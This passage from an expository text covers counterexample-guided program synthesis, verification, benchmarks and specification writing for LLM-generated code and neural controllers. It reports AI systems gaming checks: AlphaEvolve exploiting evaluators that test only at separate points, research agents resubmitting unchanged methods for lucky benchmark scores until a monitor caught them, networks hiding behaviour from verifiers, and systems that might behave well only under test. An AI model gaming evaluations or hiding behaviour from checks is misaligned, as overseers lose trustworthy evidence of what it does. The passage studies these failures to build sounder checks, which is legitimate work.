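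The specification may also be missing altogether. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier Dafny system with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it on HumanEval, a set of simple programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones contained no condition on what the program should return. For those programs, Dafny proved properties such as termination, but not that the answers were right. The example in the system's prompt contained no such condition either, so the model was following its instructions.

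Even a full specification may leave out something that matters. Breen and colleagues' specifications described the correct output but set no limit on time or memory. When they ran their 75 verified programs for easy problems on the original competition tests, 32 passed and none gave a wrong answer, but 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory.

### What to show the model, and when to start again

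Raw output from a checker can be almost useless to a language model. In *ExVerus*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) give an example from Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, where a failed proof about finding the largest number in a list produced a 3,130-line solver log full of internal names. Their system has a model write a smaller query about the original program, and a solver then returns a readable case, such as the list [−1, −1] with a current maximum of 0.

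Including the direction of the error in the feedback can also help. Vatsa and colleagues used a model to write access rules, which determine who may do what in an application. For each failure, their system reports whether the rules allow too much or too little, and gives a specific request as the counterexample when there is one. With these reports, the model solved all 100 tasks, compared with 94 with the verifier's own messages, at almost the same cost.

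A model can also write the counterexamples. In *Curriculum Proof Repair with Learned Counterexamples*, Sun, Yang and Pei (2026) trained a model to do this, rewarding counterexamples that helped it produce a proof Verus accepts. But a counterexample written by a model may be false, so it is safer to use unconfirmed ones only as hints and to store only those that a reliable tool has confirmed.

Showing the model more counterexamples seems to help only a little. When Yang and colleagues allowed one repair attempt on each of 187 faulty proofs, the model fixed 106 with ten counterexamples and 100 with one. Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp (*Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning*, 2026) gave the model one new counterexample per round, along with every earlier candidate and the reason it failed. Their loop needed 3.4 candidates on average, whereas the previous best method always generated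 25. But their checker tested only a set of training problems, so acceptance did not prove that a program would work on others.

A reasonable approach is to show the model one or two readable counterexamples when each failure is different, and a cluster when many failures have the same cause. The prompt doesn't need to include every stored counterexample, because the system can still test each candidate against all of them.

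Repeated repairs soon bring smaller gains. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*, tested several coding tools with three low-cost models and found that the first three or four repairs brought most of the improvement. The right number of repairs depends on the task, though. Breen and colleagues saw most of the gains within five rounds when the model only had to add missing proof hints, but success kept rising with further rounds when it had to write the whole program.

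Once repairs stop helping, starting again may work better than editing the same candidate further. *The Debugging Decay Index* (2025) found that well-timed fresh starts improved all six models tested, including small, older ones; Llama 3.1 8B rose from 72.6% to 82.8%. A fresh start should discard the failed candidate and the reasoning behind it, since these may keep the model on the wrong approach. It should keep the confirmed counterexamples, because any correct program must handle them.

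## Checkers that cannot examine every case

A sound checker makes it safe to accept a program from an unreliable proposer, but many problems have no such checker. Even when the specification is clear, the cases may be too numerous or too hard to analyze for any checker to rule out a failure. A checker with this limitation can answer Jha and Seshia's counterexample queries but not their correctness queries, so if it finds no counterexample, how strongly that supports the program depends on how it searched.

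### Checks up to a bound

A bounded checker checks every case up to some size but gives no information about larger ones. Suppose a program takes a 32-bit number, and the checker tries the first million inputs. If the program fails only on the input 7, the checker will find the failure, whereas a million random inputs would have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including it. But if the program fails on the upper half of all inputs, the checker will find nothing, while ten random inputs would reveal a failure with probability 0.999.

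Bounded checks work well as a filter before a proof. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs and an evaluator scores them. One task was to build small Kakeya sets, sets of points that contain a line in every direction, in number systems with a prime number of elements. They wanted constructions that work for infinitely many primes, but the evaluator could test only finitely many. When a construction did well, they asked another AI system, Deep Think, to derive and prove a formula for the set's size, then compared the formula with the actual sizes for several primes. In one case, a third system, AlphaProof, formalized the proof in Lean. The mathematicians checked the harder proofs, for sets in four and five dimensions, by hand.

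A checker can also leave gaps between the cases it examines. Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited evaluators that tested a condition such as "this function is positive everywhere" only at separate points. For instance, a checker that tests only multiples of 0.1 would accept cos(20π*x*), which equals 1 at those points but −1 halfway between them.

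### Random tests

Random tests provide only probabilistic evidence about how a candidate behaves across all inputs. Suppose we draw test inputs independently from a distribution on which the candidate fails with probability *p*. One test misses the fault with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

We can now choose *n* so that a bad candidate is unlikely to pass. Let ε be the largest failure rate we will tolerate and δ the largest acceptable chance of passing a candidate that exceeds it. If *p* is greater than ε, the chance of passing all the tests is less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−ε*n*). This is no more than δ if

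*n* ≥ (1/ε) ln(1/δ).

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 100 × ln 20, or about 300 tests. A program that fails on more than 1% of inputs therefore has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. The probability that a program which has passed is good also depends on how often the proposer produces bad programs, so it need not be 95%.

The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Earlier, it took about 4.3 billion examples to distinguish "always return 0" from programs that return 1 on a single 32-bit input. Here, 300 tests are enough, but only because we now accept a program that is wrong on one input in 4.3 billion. The formula still requires about 3 million clean tests to establish a failure rate as low as one in a million.

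Random tests can be wasteful when there are few inputs. In the max(*x*, 3) problem, the program with *t* = 2 and *k* = 3 fails only on the input 2, where it returns 2 instead of 3. Eight random tests miss this failure with probability (7/8)⁸, or about 0.34, because they can repeat some inputs and skip others. Trying each of the eight inputs once would always find it, while random testing needs 23 tests to bring the chance of a miss below 5%.

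The guarantee also holds only for the distribution that we sampled. If half the inputs in real use are 2, this program will fail half the time, although it fails on only one in eight of the test inputs. *From Equivalence Queries to PAC Learning* (Yarullin and Obiedkov, 2020) gives a more realistic example, in which an algorithm learns which combinations of attributes fit a set of 101 zoo animals. Each number of legs and each type of animal is a separate attribute, so most random combinations describe impossible animals, such as one with both two and four legs. A useless theory that rejects almost every combination would be right more than 99% of the time and would probably pass a test with ε = 0.01.

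*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) proposes replacing correctness queries with random tests when a human expert supplies the answers, since an expert may be able to classify individual examples but not confirm that a whole candidate is right. Randomness can also help the proposer when tests find a failure. *The Power of Random Counterexamples* (Angluin and Dohrn, 2017) shows that with *n* candidates, a suitable proposer needs at most log₂ *n* rounds on average, or six for 64 candidates, if the checker picks its counterexamples at random from a known distribution. Without this randomness, the number of rounds grows in proportion to *n* in the worst case. However, the result assumes a checker that always finds a counterexample if there is one.

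### How repetition weakens the check

A loop gives the checker many chances to make a mistake. Suppose the checker has a 2% chance of accepting each wrong candidate. The chance that it rejects 50 wrong candidates in a row is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that it accepts at least one is about 64%. With the 5% chance from the 300-test example, it would be as high as 92%.

Angluin's solution is to test later candidates more thoroughly. Round *i* may use up only δ/2ⁱ of the total allowance for error, so that the chances of a mistake in all rounds add up to at most δ. Replacing δ with δ/2ⁱ in the formula gives

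*qᵢ* = (1/ε)(ln(1/δ) + *i* ln 2)

tests in round *i*, rounded up. Yarullin and Obiedkov instead allow δ/(*i*(*i* + 1)) for round *i*. These allowances also add up to δ but shrink more slowly, so later rounds need fewer tests. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the numbers are:

| | Angluin | Yarullin and Obiedkov |
|---|---|---|
| Tests in round 1 | 369 | 369 |
| Tests in round 10 | 993 | 770 |
| Tests in round 50 | 3,766 | 1,084 |
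| Maximum over 50 rounds | about 103,000 | about 45,000 |

If we know there will be at most 50 rounds, we can divide δ equally among them. Each round then needs 691 tests, for a total of at most about 35,000.

All these formulas require new tests in every round, drawn after the proposer has chosen its candidate. The stored counterexamples don't count as evidence, because the proposer built the candidate to pass them. The same is true of a fixed set of tests that earlier failures have revealed to the proposer.

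The risk grows faster if the proposer learns what the checker misses. In the example above, if a wrong candidate's chance of passing the check rises from 0.02 to 0.1 after the first ten, the chance of accepting at least one of the 50 rises from 0.64 to 0.99.

A stronger proposer can have a similar effect without learning anything about the checker, because its mistakes are harder to spot. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 language models on HumanEval, using the original unit tests as the checker and a larger set of tests to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, but 31% of those from GPT-4o. These are old models, but ranking all 17 by ability gave almost the same order as ranking them by the share of their wrong programs that the original tests accepted.

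False acceptances matter most on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts every correct candidate and 2% of wrong ones. If one proposal in ten is correct, about 85% of the accepted candidates are correct. If only one in a thousand is correct, that share falls to about 5%. Iyengar proves that the success rate cannot exceed this share, however many candidates the proposer generates. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found that when wrong answers are penalized, extra attempts can do more harm than good. The model solves the easy tasks within a few attempts, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong.

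### Numerical solvers and neural certificates

Control engineers often need a condition to hold at every point of a continuous region, which no finite set of tests can establish. To prove that a pendulum settles at its resting position, for example, they look for a Lyapunov function. Like energy, it is zero at the resting position and positive everywhere else, and it decreases along every path the system can take. A barrier certificate is a similar function that proves a system can't get from its starting states to a dangerous one.

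Both can take the form of a neural network, and CEGIS can find them by training the network on sample states and adding each counterexample to the training data. As *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) points out, the training doesn't have to be reliable as long as the final check is sound.

Solvers for such problems usually work with a small numerical tolerance, which can produce false counterexamples. For Lyapunov functions, this happens near the resting position, where both the function and its rate of decrease approach zero, so the solver can't distinguish a correct function from one that narrowly fails. Engineers therefore exclude a small zone around that position from the check. According to *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026), the zone's radius is about 0.01 for one existing tool, LyZNet, and 0.0001 for another,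 FOSSIL. The paper's own tool, Hyperlyve, reduces it to 0.000001.

A separate argument can cover the excluded zone. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions outside the zone. Near the resting position, the system is almost linear, and a standard eigenvalue calculation showed that small disturbances die out.

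Hyperlyve is faster than many earlier tools because it divides the problem into simpler pieces. Its networks use units that are linear on each side of a threshold, so they split the region into many-sided blocks, and the Lyapunov function is linear within each block. A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner, so the tool can confirm that the function is positive by checking only the corners. To check that the function decreases, it repeatedly subdivides each block and computes bounds on the rate of change. Every block that fails can provide a counterexample, so a single round may return many, as when one round for a pendulum with a neural controller produced 15.

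Yarbrough and colleagues compared the time in seconds that each tool needed to find and prove a Lyapunov function, with a limit of one hour:

| System | Variables | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 11 |
| Lorenz system | 3 | Over 3,600 | 251 | 43 |
| Robot arm with a neural controller | 4 | Over 3,600 | Over 3,600 | 3,194 |
| Epidemic in a network of 4 groups | 4 | 3 | Over 3,600 | 6 |
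| Epidemic in a network of 10 groups | 10 | Over 3,600 | Not reported | 77 |

The comparison is not exact, because LyZNet proves stability only for a region it finds itself, whereas the other two tools cover the whole region the user specifies. Hyperlyve's check is sound and complete in theory, but only if the subdivision can continue as long as necessary. The robot arm took almost the full hour, although it has only four variables.

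Some methods provide less than a proof. The first stage of *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) stops when fewer than 1% of sampled states violate the conditions and the set of stored counterexamples has stopped growing. This may be a good point to end training, but a Lyapunov proof allows no exceptions, since a path through the violating states might never return to rest. When engineers have recordings of a system but no equations for it, a probabilistic guarantee may be the best they can get. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) derives one from a finite number of observed paths.

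Even a complete proof may not apply to the network that runs. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with hidden behavior that depends on such differences. Every verifier tested missed the behavior in the hardest cases, because each analyzed an idealized version of the network. Verifiers also contain bugs, so *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) recommends that they output a proof that a much simpler program can check. This guards against these bugs, but the proof must still describe the network as the computer runs it.

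### Adversarial training

Exact solvers are slow, so some methods search for counterexamples with gradients instead. They start from a state and repeatedly change it in the direction that makes the violation worse. *PolarNet* (2026) notes that this approximate search makes training more efficient. But the search can get stuck before it reaches a counterexample, so finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

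Adversarial training uses the same kind of search to make neural networks more robust. For an image classifier, the training algorithm repeatedly searches for a small change to a training image that makes the current network mislabel it, then adjusts the network to label the changed image correctly.

This is a counterexample loop, but the standard version does not store counterexamples permanently. An adjustment that fixes the current counterexample can undo the fix for an earlier one, as happened in the max(*x*, 3) loop that kept only its latest counterexample. Hyperlyve's training data, by contrast, includes the counterexamples from all previous rounds.

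Keeping the stored attacks in the training data still doesn't guarantee that the next network handles them all, because training reduces the average error and may leave some stored cases wrong. As with a language model, the remedy is to test each new network on the stored cases before accepting it. Passing this test shows only that the network handles old attacks, so a robustness claim also needs a new search for attacks or a proof.

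### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a rule for scoring the answers. It resembles a set of random tests, but its designers usually choose the cases by hand or from convenient sources, so there may be no well-defined distribution to which the sampling guarantee applies. A high score can mean that a candidate has the desired behavior in general, or only that it does well on questions like those in the benchmark.

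*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment on loops of this kind, conducted through a research program at Anthropic. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Each agent proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes, received the model's benchmark scores and tried again, for up to 48 hours. The agents never saw the test cases, so they learned how well a method had done but not which cases it had failed on.

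Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result, combined across three to five benchmarks. A method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues report that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap, for flattery, to 96%, for exploiting flaws in a stated goal. These numbers are somewhat too high because each is the best of many noisy results, usually more than 150.

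The researchers also hid one benchmark per behavior from the agents, and the top method beat the untrained model on all ten. This is good evidence that the improvements extended beyond the visible tests, although some hidden benchmarks were very similar to the visible ones. For power seeking, for example, the hidden test used other games from the same collection.

But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains mostly did not carry over to others. For hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and on a third the model got worse (−11.9%). In a larger experiment, three teams each used a different benchmark to try to stop a model from obeying disguised harmful requests. On average, the winning methods produced almost no improvement on the tests their teams had not used.

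One reason is that a model can score well on a benchmark of harmful requests by refusing everything. The researchers therefore also checked harmless requests, and rejected methods that made the model refuse too many of them. On two of the three benchmarks, the rejected methods scored much higher than the accepted ones (80% against 29%, and 95% against 43%).

As a further test, the researchers used Petri, a tool in which an AI model invents new scenarios to provoke the bad behavior and a judge model scores the worst response from 1 to 10. For two behaviors, they audited methods from different positions on the leaderboard. Lower scores are better:

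| Method | Deception | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. The top-ranked method for deception did no better than a mid-ranked one, so the last gains on the benchmarks may have had little effect on behavior. But Chen and colleagues had only four methods for each behavior, so they can't tell whether the benefit stops or just becomes too small to measure.

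A benchmark can also be too imprecise to detect harm. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general abilities, but their samples were so small that a drop of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points could pass. All the winning methods passed, even though they lowered the instruction-following score for all ten behaviors, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

Agents also tried to exploit the noise. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, which is the simplest form of the false-acceptance problem. One of these resubmissions reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a winning method.

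### Human and model judges

Some behavior has no answer key, so a person or another AI model must judge each case. Asking several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar examined the verdicts of eight language models on answers to 500 math problems. On average, they accepted 93.1% of correct answers and 50.7% of wrong ones. If their mistakes had been independent, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight models. The actual share was a third.

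Taking a majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, therefore made little difference. It raised the acceptance rate to 95.5% for correct answers, but also to 53.4% for wrong ones. On a set of difficult science questions, however, the same procedure reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 candidates per question, raised the share of questions with a correct final answer by 4.8 percentage points.

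Judges can also reject correct work. When Iyengar used a language model to filter one proposed software fix per task, the success rate fell from 32.5% to 25.1%, because no second attempt replaced the good fixes that the judge rejected. The damage could be worse in a counterexample loop, because the loop may store the false rejection as a false counterexample.

Human judges may be no safer. Chen and colleagues chose behaviors with established benchmarks partly because people can miss an automated researcher's errors on tasks that are hard to supervise. A judge's error rate also depends on whose work it is judging. Iyengar tested 19 reward models, which give each answer a numerical score, and found that 16 passed more wrong answers from a stronger model than from a weaker one at the same passing score. The difference disappeared when he set a separate passing score for each model's answers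 so that 90% of the correct ones passed. Anyone who uses such a judge should therefore measure its errors again whenever the proposer changes, which requires cases with known answers.

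## Obtaining a specification when none is written

Every loop so far has had a correct specification written in advance. Suppose instead that the programmer who wants max(*x*, 3) writes only that the output must be at least *x* and at least 3. The right program meets both conditions, but so does the program with *t* = 7 and *k* = 7, which returns 7 on every input. If the proposer tries this program first, the checker will accept it. The guarantee holds because the program meets the specification, but the program is useless to the programmer.

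Nineteen of the 64 candidates meet this specification, but only two of them compute max(*x*, 3). A better checker would still accept the other 17, because they meet the specification. We could rule them out by also requiring the output to be either *x* or 3, but we only know to add this because we already know the answer.

### Too weak and too strong

A specification is too weak if it allows behavior the user doesn't want, and too strong if it forbids behavior the user wants. Suppose the user wants a program that returns max(*x*, 3). The specification "the output is max(*x*, 3) and is less than 7" is too strong, because it forbids the correct output for the input 7. The specification "the output is always 3" is both too strong and too weak, because for the input 5 it forbids the correct output, 5, and allows a wrong one, 3.

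With the too-strong specification, the loop would report that no candidate works, because all 64 return 7 on the input 7, and the programmer would know that something was wrong. A specification that is too weak produces no such warning, as with the Dafny programs that passed verification without any condition on what they returned.

Papers use conflicting names for these faults. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification "unsound" if it is too weak and "incomplete" if it is too strong. If *S* is the set of input-output pairs the specification allows and *U* is the set the user wants, then "sound" means *S* ⊆ *U*, "complete" means *U* ⊆ *S*, and a correct specification has *S* = *U*. But in *POSTCONDBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for generated specifications, a specification is "complete" if it rejects every buggy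 program in a test set, so an "incomplete" one is too weak.

A specification can allow several behaviors without being faulty. Jha and Seshia call a specification partial if it allows more than one correct program. A request for any route under ten kilometers is partial, but it is too weak only if the user would be unhappy with some of those routes.

### Asking about single cases

People can often say what a program should do on one input even if they can't state a rule for all inputs. *Towards Automated System Synthesis Using SCIDUCTION* (Jha, 2011) gives the example of switching off the rightmost unbroken run of 1s in a binary number. People can easily see that 110110 should become 110000. But the natural logical specification has four "for every" conditions inside a "there exists", which most programmers would struggle to write and current tools to check.

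Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, introduced a loop that needs only such single answers. It looks for a distinguishing input, an input on which two candidates that fit all the evidence so far give different outputs, and asks the user which output is right:

1. Pick any input, ask the user for the right output, and store the pair.
2. Look for a candidate that fits every stored pair. If there is none, stop: the candidate space doesn't contain the right program.
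3. Look for a second candidate that also fits every stored pair, and an input on which the two differ. If there is none, stop and return the first candidate.
4. Ask the user for the right output on that input, store the pair, and return to step 2.

In the notation we used for sketches, where *c* is the current candidate and (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ) are the stored pairs, step 3 asks:

∃*c*′ ∃*x* such that Sketch(*x*ᵢ, *c*′) = *y*ᵢ for every stored pair, and Sketch(*x*, *c*) ≠ Sketch(*x*, *c*′).

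This is a "there exists" question. The loop can work without a specification because the solver never has to compare a candidate with one on all inputs. Each answer rules out at least one of the two candidates, since they can't both be right.

Here is how the loop finds max(*x*, 3):

| Two candidates that fit the answers so far | Question | User's answer | What the answer requires | Candidates left |
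|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | Input 0 | 3 | *k* = 3 and *t* ≥ 1 | 7 |
| *t* = 1 and *t* = 7, both with *k* = 3 | Input 4 | 4 | *t* ≤ 4 | 4 |
| *t* = 1 and *t* = 3, both with *k* = 3 | Input 2 | 3 | *t* ≥ 3 | 2 |

The last two candidates, *t* = 3 and *t* = 4, give the same output on every input, so the solver finds no distinguishing input and the loop ends after three questions.

#### How many questions it takes

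Jha tested the method on 22 bit-manipulation tasks from *Hacker's Delight*, a collection of programming tricks. Each candidate program connected components from a library, such as "add 1" and "bitwise and". One task was to turn the rightmost group of consecutive 1s into 0s. In one run, the first question was the input 01011, whose correct output is 01000. Both (*x* + 1) & (*x* − 1) and (*x* + 1) & *x* fit this answer, but on 00000 the first returns 00001 and the second returns 00000. The user's answer for 00000 was 00000, which ruled out the first program. After seven answers, the only function left was (((*x* − 1) | *x*) + 1) & *x*, where | keeps the 1s that appear in either number.

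The table compares Jha's fastest version with one that queries random inputs. The fastest version also chooses its first few inputs partly at random, but ensures they cover every combination of the last two bits.

| Task | Rounds | Time (seconds) | Rounds with random inputs | Time with random inputs (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch off the rightmost run of 1s | 7 | 65 | 13 | 164 |
| Smaller of two numbers | 13 | 21 | 17 | 217 |
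| Next higher number with as many 1s | 8 | 272 | 15 | 1,074 |
| Round up to a power of 2 | 9 | 186 | No result in an hour | |

Across all 22 tasks, the fastest version needed between 3 and 13 rounds, few enough for a person to answer by hand.

The "user" can also be a program. Jha applied the method to three pieces of deliberately obscured code, two of them based on the Conficker and MyDoom worms. The code was too tangled to analyze but easy to run, so its outputs served as the answers. The MyDoom routine returns a different piece of text for each of the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and nothing for any other number. A random 32-bit input is almost never one of those four, so the version that used random inputs ran out of time. The version that used only distinguishing inputs found a clean equivalent in five rounds and half a second.

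#### The question that the loop never asks

Suppose the user wants max(*x*, 3) for inputs 0 to 6 but 0 for the input 7, perhaps because 7 is an error code. The three questions and answers would be the same, and the loop would return the same program. It would never query the input 7, because all 64 candidates return 7 there and so no two disagree.

The guarantee therefore holds only if the candidate space contains the right program. If it doesn't, *Sciduction* (2012) explains, the loop may report that no candidate fits, or it may return a wrong program that fits every answer. The outcome can depend on which inputs the loop happens to query. Suppose the user wanted 0 for the input 5 instead. No candidate returns 3 on 0, 4 on 4 and 0 on 5, so a query about 5 would expose the problem, but the run above never made one.

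In Jha's experiments, the condition failed for 13 of the 22 tasks. The standard library of components could not build the right program, and the user had to add more. But Jha reports that this became clear during the loop, when no candidate could fit the answers, rather than in a final check of a finished program. He concludes that, when no such check is available, we can treat the returned program as correct "for all practical purposes". This seems reasonable for bit tricks, where a missing component usually affects many inputs. It is less convincing when the exception is a single rare case, like the error code.

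Asking the user about some random inputs at the end would help with common exceptions, but not rare ones. By the formula for random tests, the user would need to answer about 300 questions to be reasonably confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

The user's answers must also be right. Suppose the user mistakenly says that the input 2 should give 2. That leaves only *t* = 1 and *t* = 2, which differ on the input 1. The user correctly answers 3, and the loop returns the wrong value, *t* = 2. A checker with a written specification would have caught this error, but here nothing contradicts it.

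### Translating a description into logic

Users who can describe what they want in a sentence may prefer not to answer questions. A language model can translate the sentence into a formal specification, a process researchers call autoformalization. But the user then has to trust the translation, so we need a way to test it.

#### Testing a specification with buggy programs

If we have a program that we trust, we can check that the specification accepts its outputs. This detects specifications that are too strong, but a specification with no conditions would also pass. So researchers also test the specification on mutants, which are copies of the program with small deliberate bugs. A mutant that passes is a counterexample to the specification. In the opening example, "always return 7" would be such a counterexample, showing that "at least *x* and at least 3" is too weak.

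Models often write specifications that fail this second test. Richter and Wehrheim (2025), in *Beyond Postconditions*, asked language models to write contracts for 164 simple Python tasks. A contract states which inputs a program accepts and what it must return. According to Dai and colleagues' account of the study, only 39.5% of the GPT-5 contracts that raised no false alarms on the correct program also rejected every buggy mutant. Newer models may do better.

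Mutants can also help to write the specification. To build its reference answers, *POSTCONDBENCH* showed a model the original code and how each mutant differed from it, and asked for conditions that hold for the original but fail for the mutants. The method finds only faults that resemble one of the mutants, and it needs a correct program to start from, so it can't be used to write a specification before any program exists.

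#### When the most common translation is wrong

Without a trusted program, we could ask a model for many translations and choose the most common meaning. This works if the model's mistakes are scattered, but they often aren't. Dai and colleagues give an example from a task of finding the largest position *i* in a list where the number is smaller than the one before it, or −1 if there is none. Positions start at 0, so for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3] the answer is 1.

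When asked for 30 specifications, the model Qwen3.6-Flash gave five correct ones. Eight others allowed −1 for every list, even one where such a position exists, so this mistake won the vote by eight to five. A program that doesn't check position 1 returns −1 for [6, 0, 1, 2, 3], and the winning specification accepts that wrong answer.

Dai and colleagues try to break up such shared mistakes by making the model express the same task in two different formal languages. Their method works as follows:

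1. Ask the model for ten draft specifications in ordinary logic.
2. Cut the drafts into pieces in two different ways, and use each set of pieces as the vocabulary of a new language.
3. Ask the model for ten specifications in each language.
4. Accept a specification only if a solver proves it equivalent to one written in the other language.

One language might build the statement "if the list is empty, the answer is −1" from two pieces, "if the list is empty, then …" and "the answer is −1", while the other might use three, "if … then …", "the list is empty" and "the answer is −1". The two formulas express the same statement but have different structures. A solver chooses the pieces so that this holds for every draft, which makes it harder for the model to repeat a mistake by copying the same structure.

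They tested the method with three model settings on HumanEval+, a set of simple tasks, and LiveCodeBench, a set of harder competition problems. Among accepted specifications that did not reject correct outputs, those from the paired languages rejected 98.6% of the buggy programs on HumanEval+ and 96.2% on LiveCodeBench. Those from the best alternative method rejected 92.8% and 78.3%.

These percentages exclude specifications that were too strong and tasks for which the method accepted no specification. The next table includes both. Its second and third columns show the share of accepted specifications that allowed every correct output and rejected every buggy program in the tests, averaged over the three model settings. "Round trip" means translating each specification into English and back, and keeping it if the meaning stays the same.

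| Method | Accepted specifications that passed all tests, HumanEval+ | Same, LiveCodeBench | Tasks with an accepted specification, HumanEval+ | Same, LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired languages | 60% | 57% | 30% | 9% |
| Majority meaning | 52% | 43% | 73% | 49% |
| Round trip | 49% | 28% | 65% | 52% |

Even with the best method, about four in ten accepted specifications did not pass all the tests. Some of these may be correct, because solver timeouts also counted as failures. The method's main advantage is that it more often accepts no specification. Only 39% of HumanEval+ tasks and 13% of LiveCodeBench tasks had at least one correct initial draft. The other two methods accepted specifications for far more tasks than this, so they must have accepted many wrong ones.

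Using paired languages made shared mistakes less common but did not eliminate them. When two specifications were both wrong, they had the same meaning in 25.2% of cases if the model wrote both in ordinary logic, and in 21.9% if it wrote them in different languages. On LiveCodeBench, the share fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Most wrong acceptances happened when none of the drafts was correct. The specifications in both languages come from the same drafts, so a misunderstanding shared by all the drafts can appear in both.

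The models were also small and fast (GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash), and stronger models would probably produce more correct drafts. But stronger models can share mistakes too, so a user can't rely on agreement alone.

#### When the description has two meanings

Some translations disagree because the description itself is unclear. One HumanEval+ task is to check whether a second word, or any rotation of it, appears inside a first word. The description doesn't give the expected answer when the second word is empty. When Dai and colleagues asked for translations in ordinary logic, 13 of the 22 valid ones gave "true" for this case and only two gave "false". Eight out of ten translations in one of the new languages gave "false", and all ten in the other gave "true".

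Voting cannot settle this, because the answer depends on what the user wants. But the disagreement shows which question to ask the user. The words "abc" and "" form a distinguishing input for two specifications, just as 4 did for two programs.

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) presents Monty, a system that ends with such a question. Monty translates statements about Java methods, such as the statement that after an element is inserted into a list at a valid index, the list should hold that element at that index.

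Monty asks a model for several formal versions, then has it describe each one in English and compare that description with the original, clause by clause. One version required the index to be less than the length of the list. This is too restrictive, since a program can also insert an element at the end, and this version scored low in the comparison.

Next, Monty runs the method on automatically generated tests to see which versions hold. It keeps both the best version that passes and the best version that fails, because the user may have written the statement to catch a bug, in which case the right translation should fail. It then looks for a case on which the two differ. Here they differed when the inserted element was null, Java's marker for "no object", because one of them crashed on it. The user says whether the intended statement should hold in that case, and Monty keeps the version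 that matches the answer.

On 541 statements about 22 Java classes, Monty improved precision, the share of returned translations that were correct. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a relatively small model, precision rose from 75% to 91.6% on one dataset and from 64% to 85% on another. The improvement was smaller with stronger models, which already make fewer mistakes. A program that knew the correct translation played the user, so the experiments didn't test how well the system works when people misread a question or haven't decided what they want.

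The final question also can't help if both remaining versions share a mistake, because the system asks only about cases on which its candidates disagree. The error code that no candidate could return is an example of the same problem.

### Specifications for AI systems themselves

A specification for a sorting program describes lists, but a specification for the safety of an AI system would have to describe the system's effects on the world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers should try to write one. Their approach has three parts:

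- A world model, a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

This is the familiar question of whether P(*x*, *y*) holds for every *y*, where *x* is the AI system or one of its plans, *y* is a situation the world model allows, and P is the safety specification.

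The argument for this approach is that a proof covers every situation in the model, including those nobody thought to test. Developers can't test every situation, and a capable system might behave well only when it recognizes a test. A machine can also check the proof, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it.

*Sciduction* contains a small example of the same structure, in which the task was to decide when an automatic transmission should change gear. The world model was a set of equations for the car's motion, and the specification required the speed to stay between 0 and 60 and the transmission to be at least 50% efficient whenever the speed was 5 or more. The method found safe speed ranges for each gear change, such as 13.29 to 26.70 for switching from first to second. But the guarantee depended on the assumptions that the simulator always gave the right answer and that the safe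 speeds formed simple ranges. If engineers can't justify both assumptions, *Sciduction* recommends that they verify the finished design separately.

#### What has come of it

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million to develop these ideas through a program called Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its first director. But nobody has yet produced such a guarantee for a general-purpose AI system.

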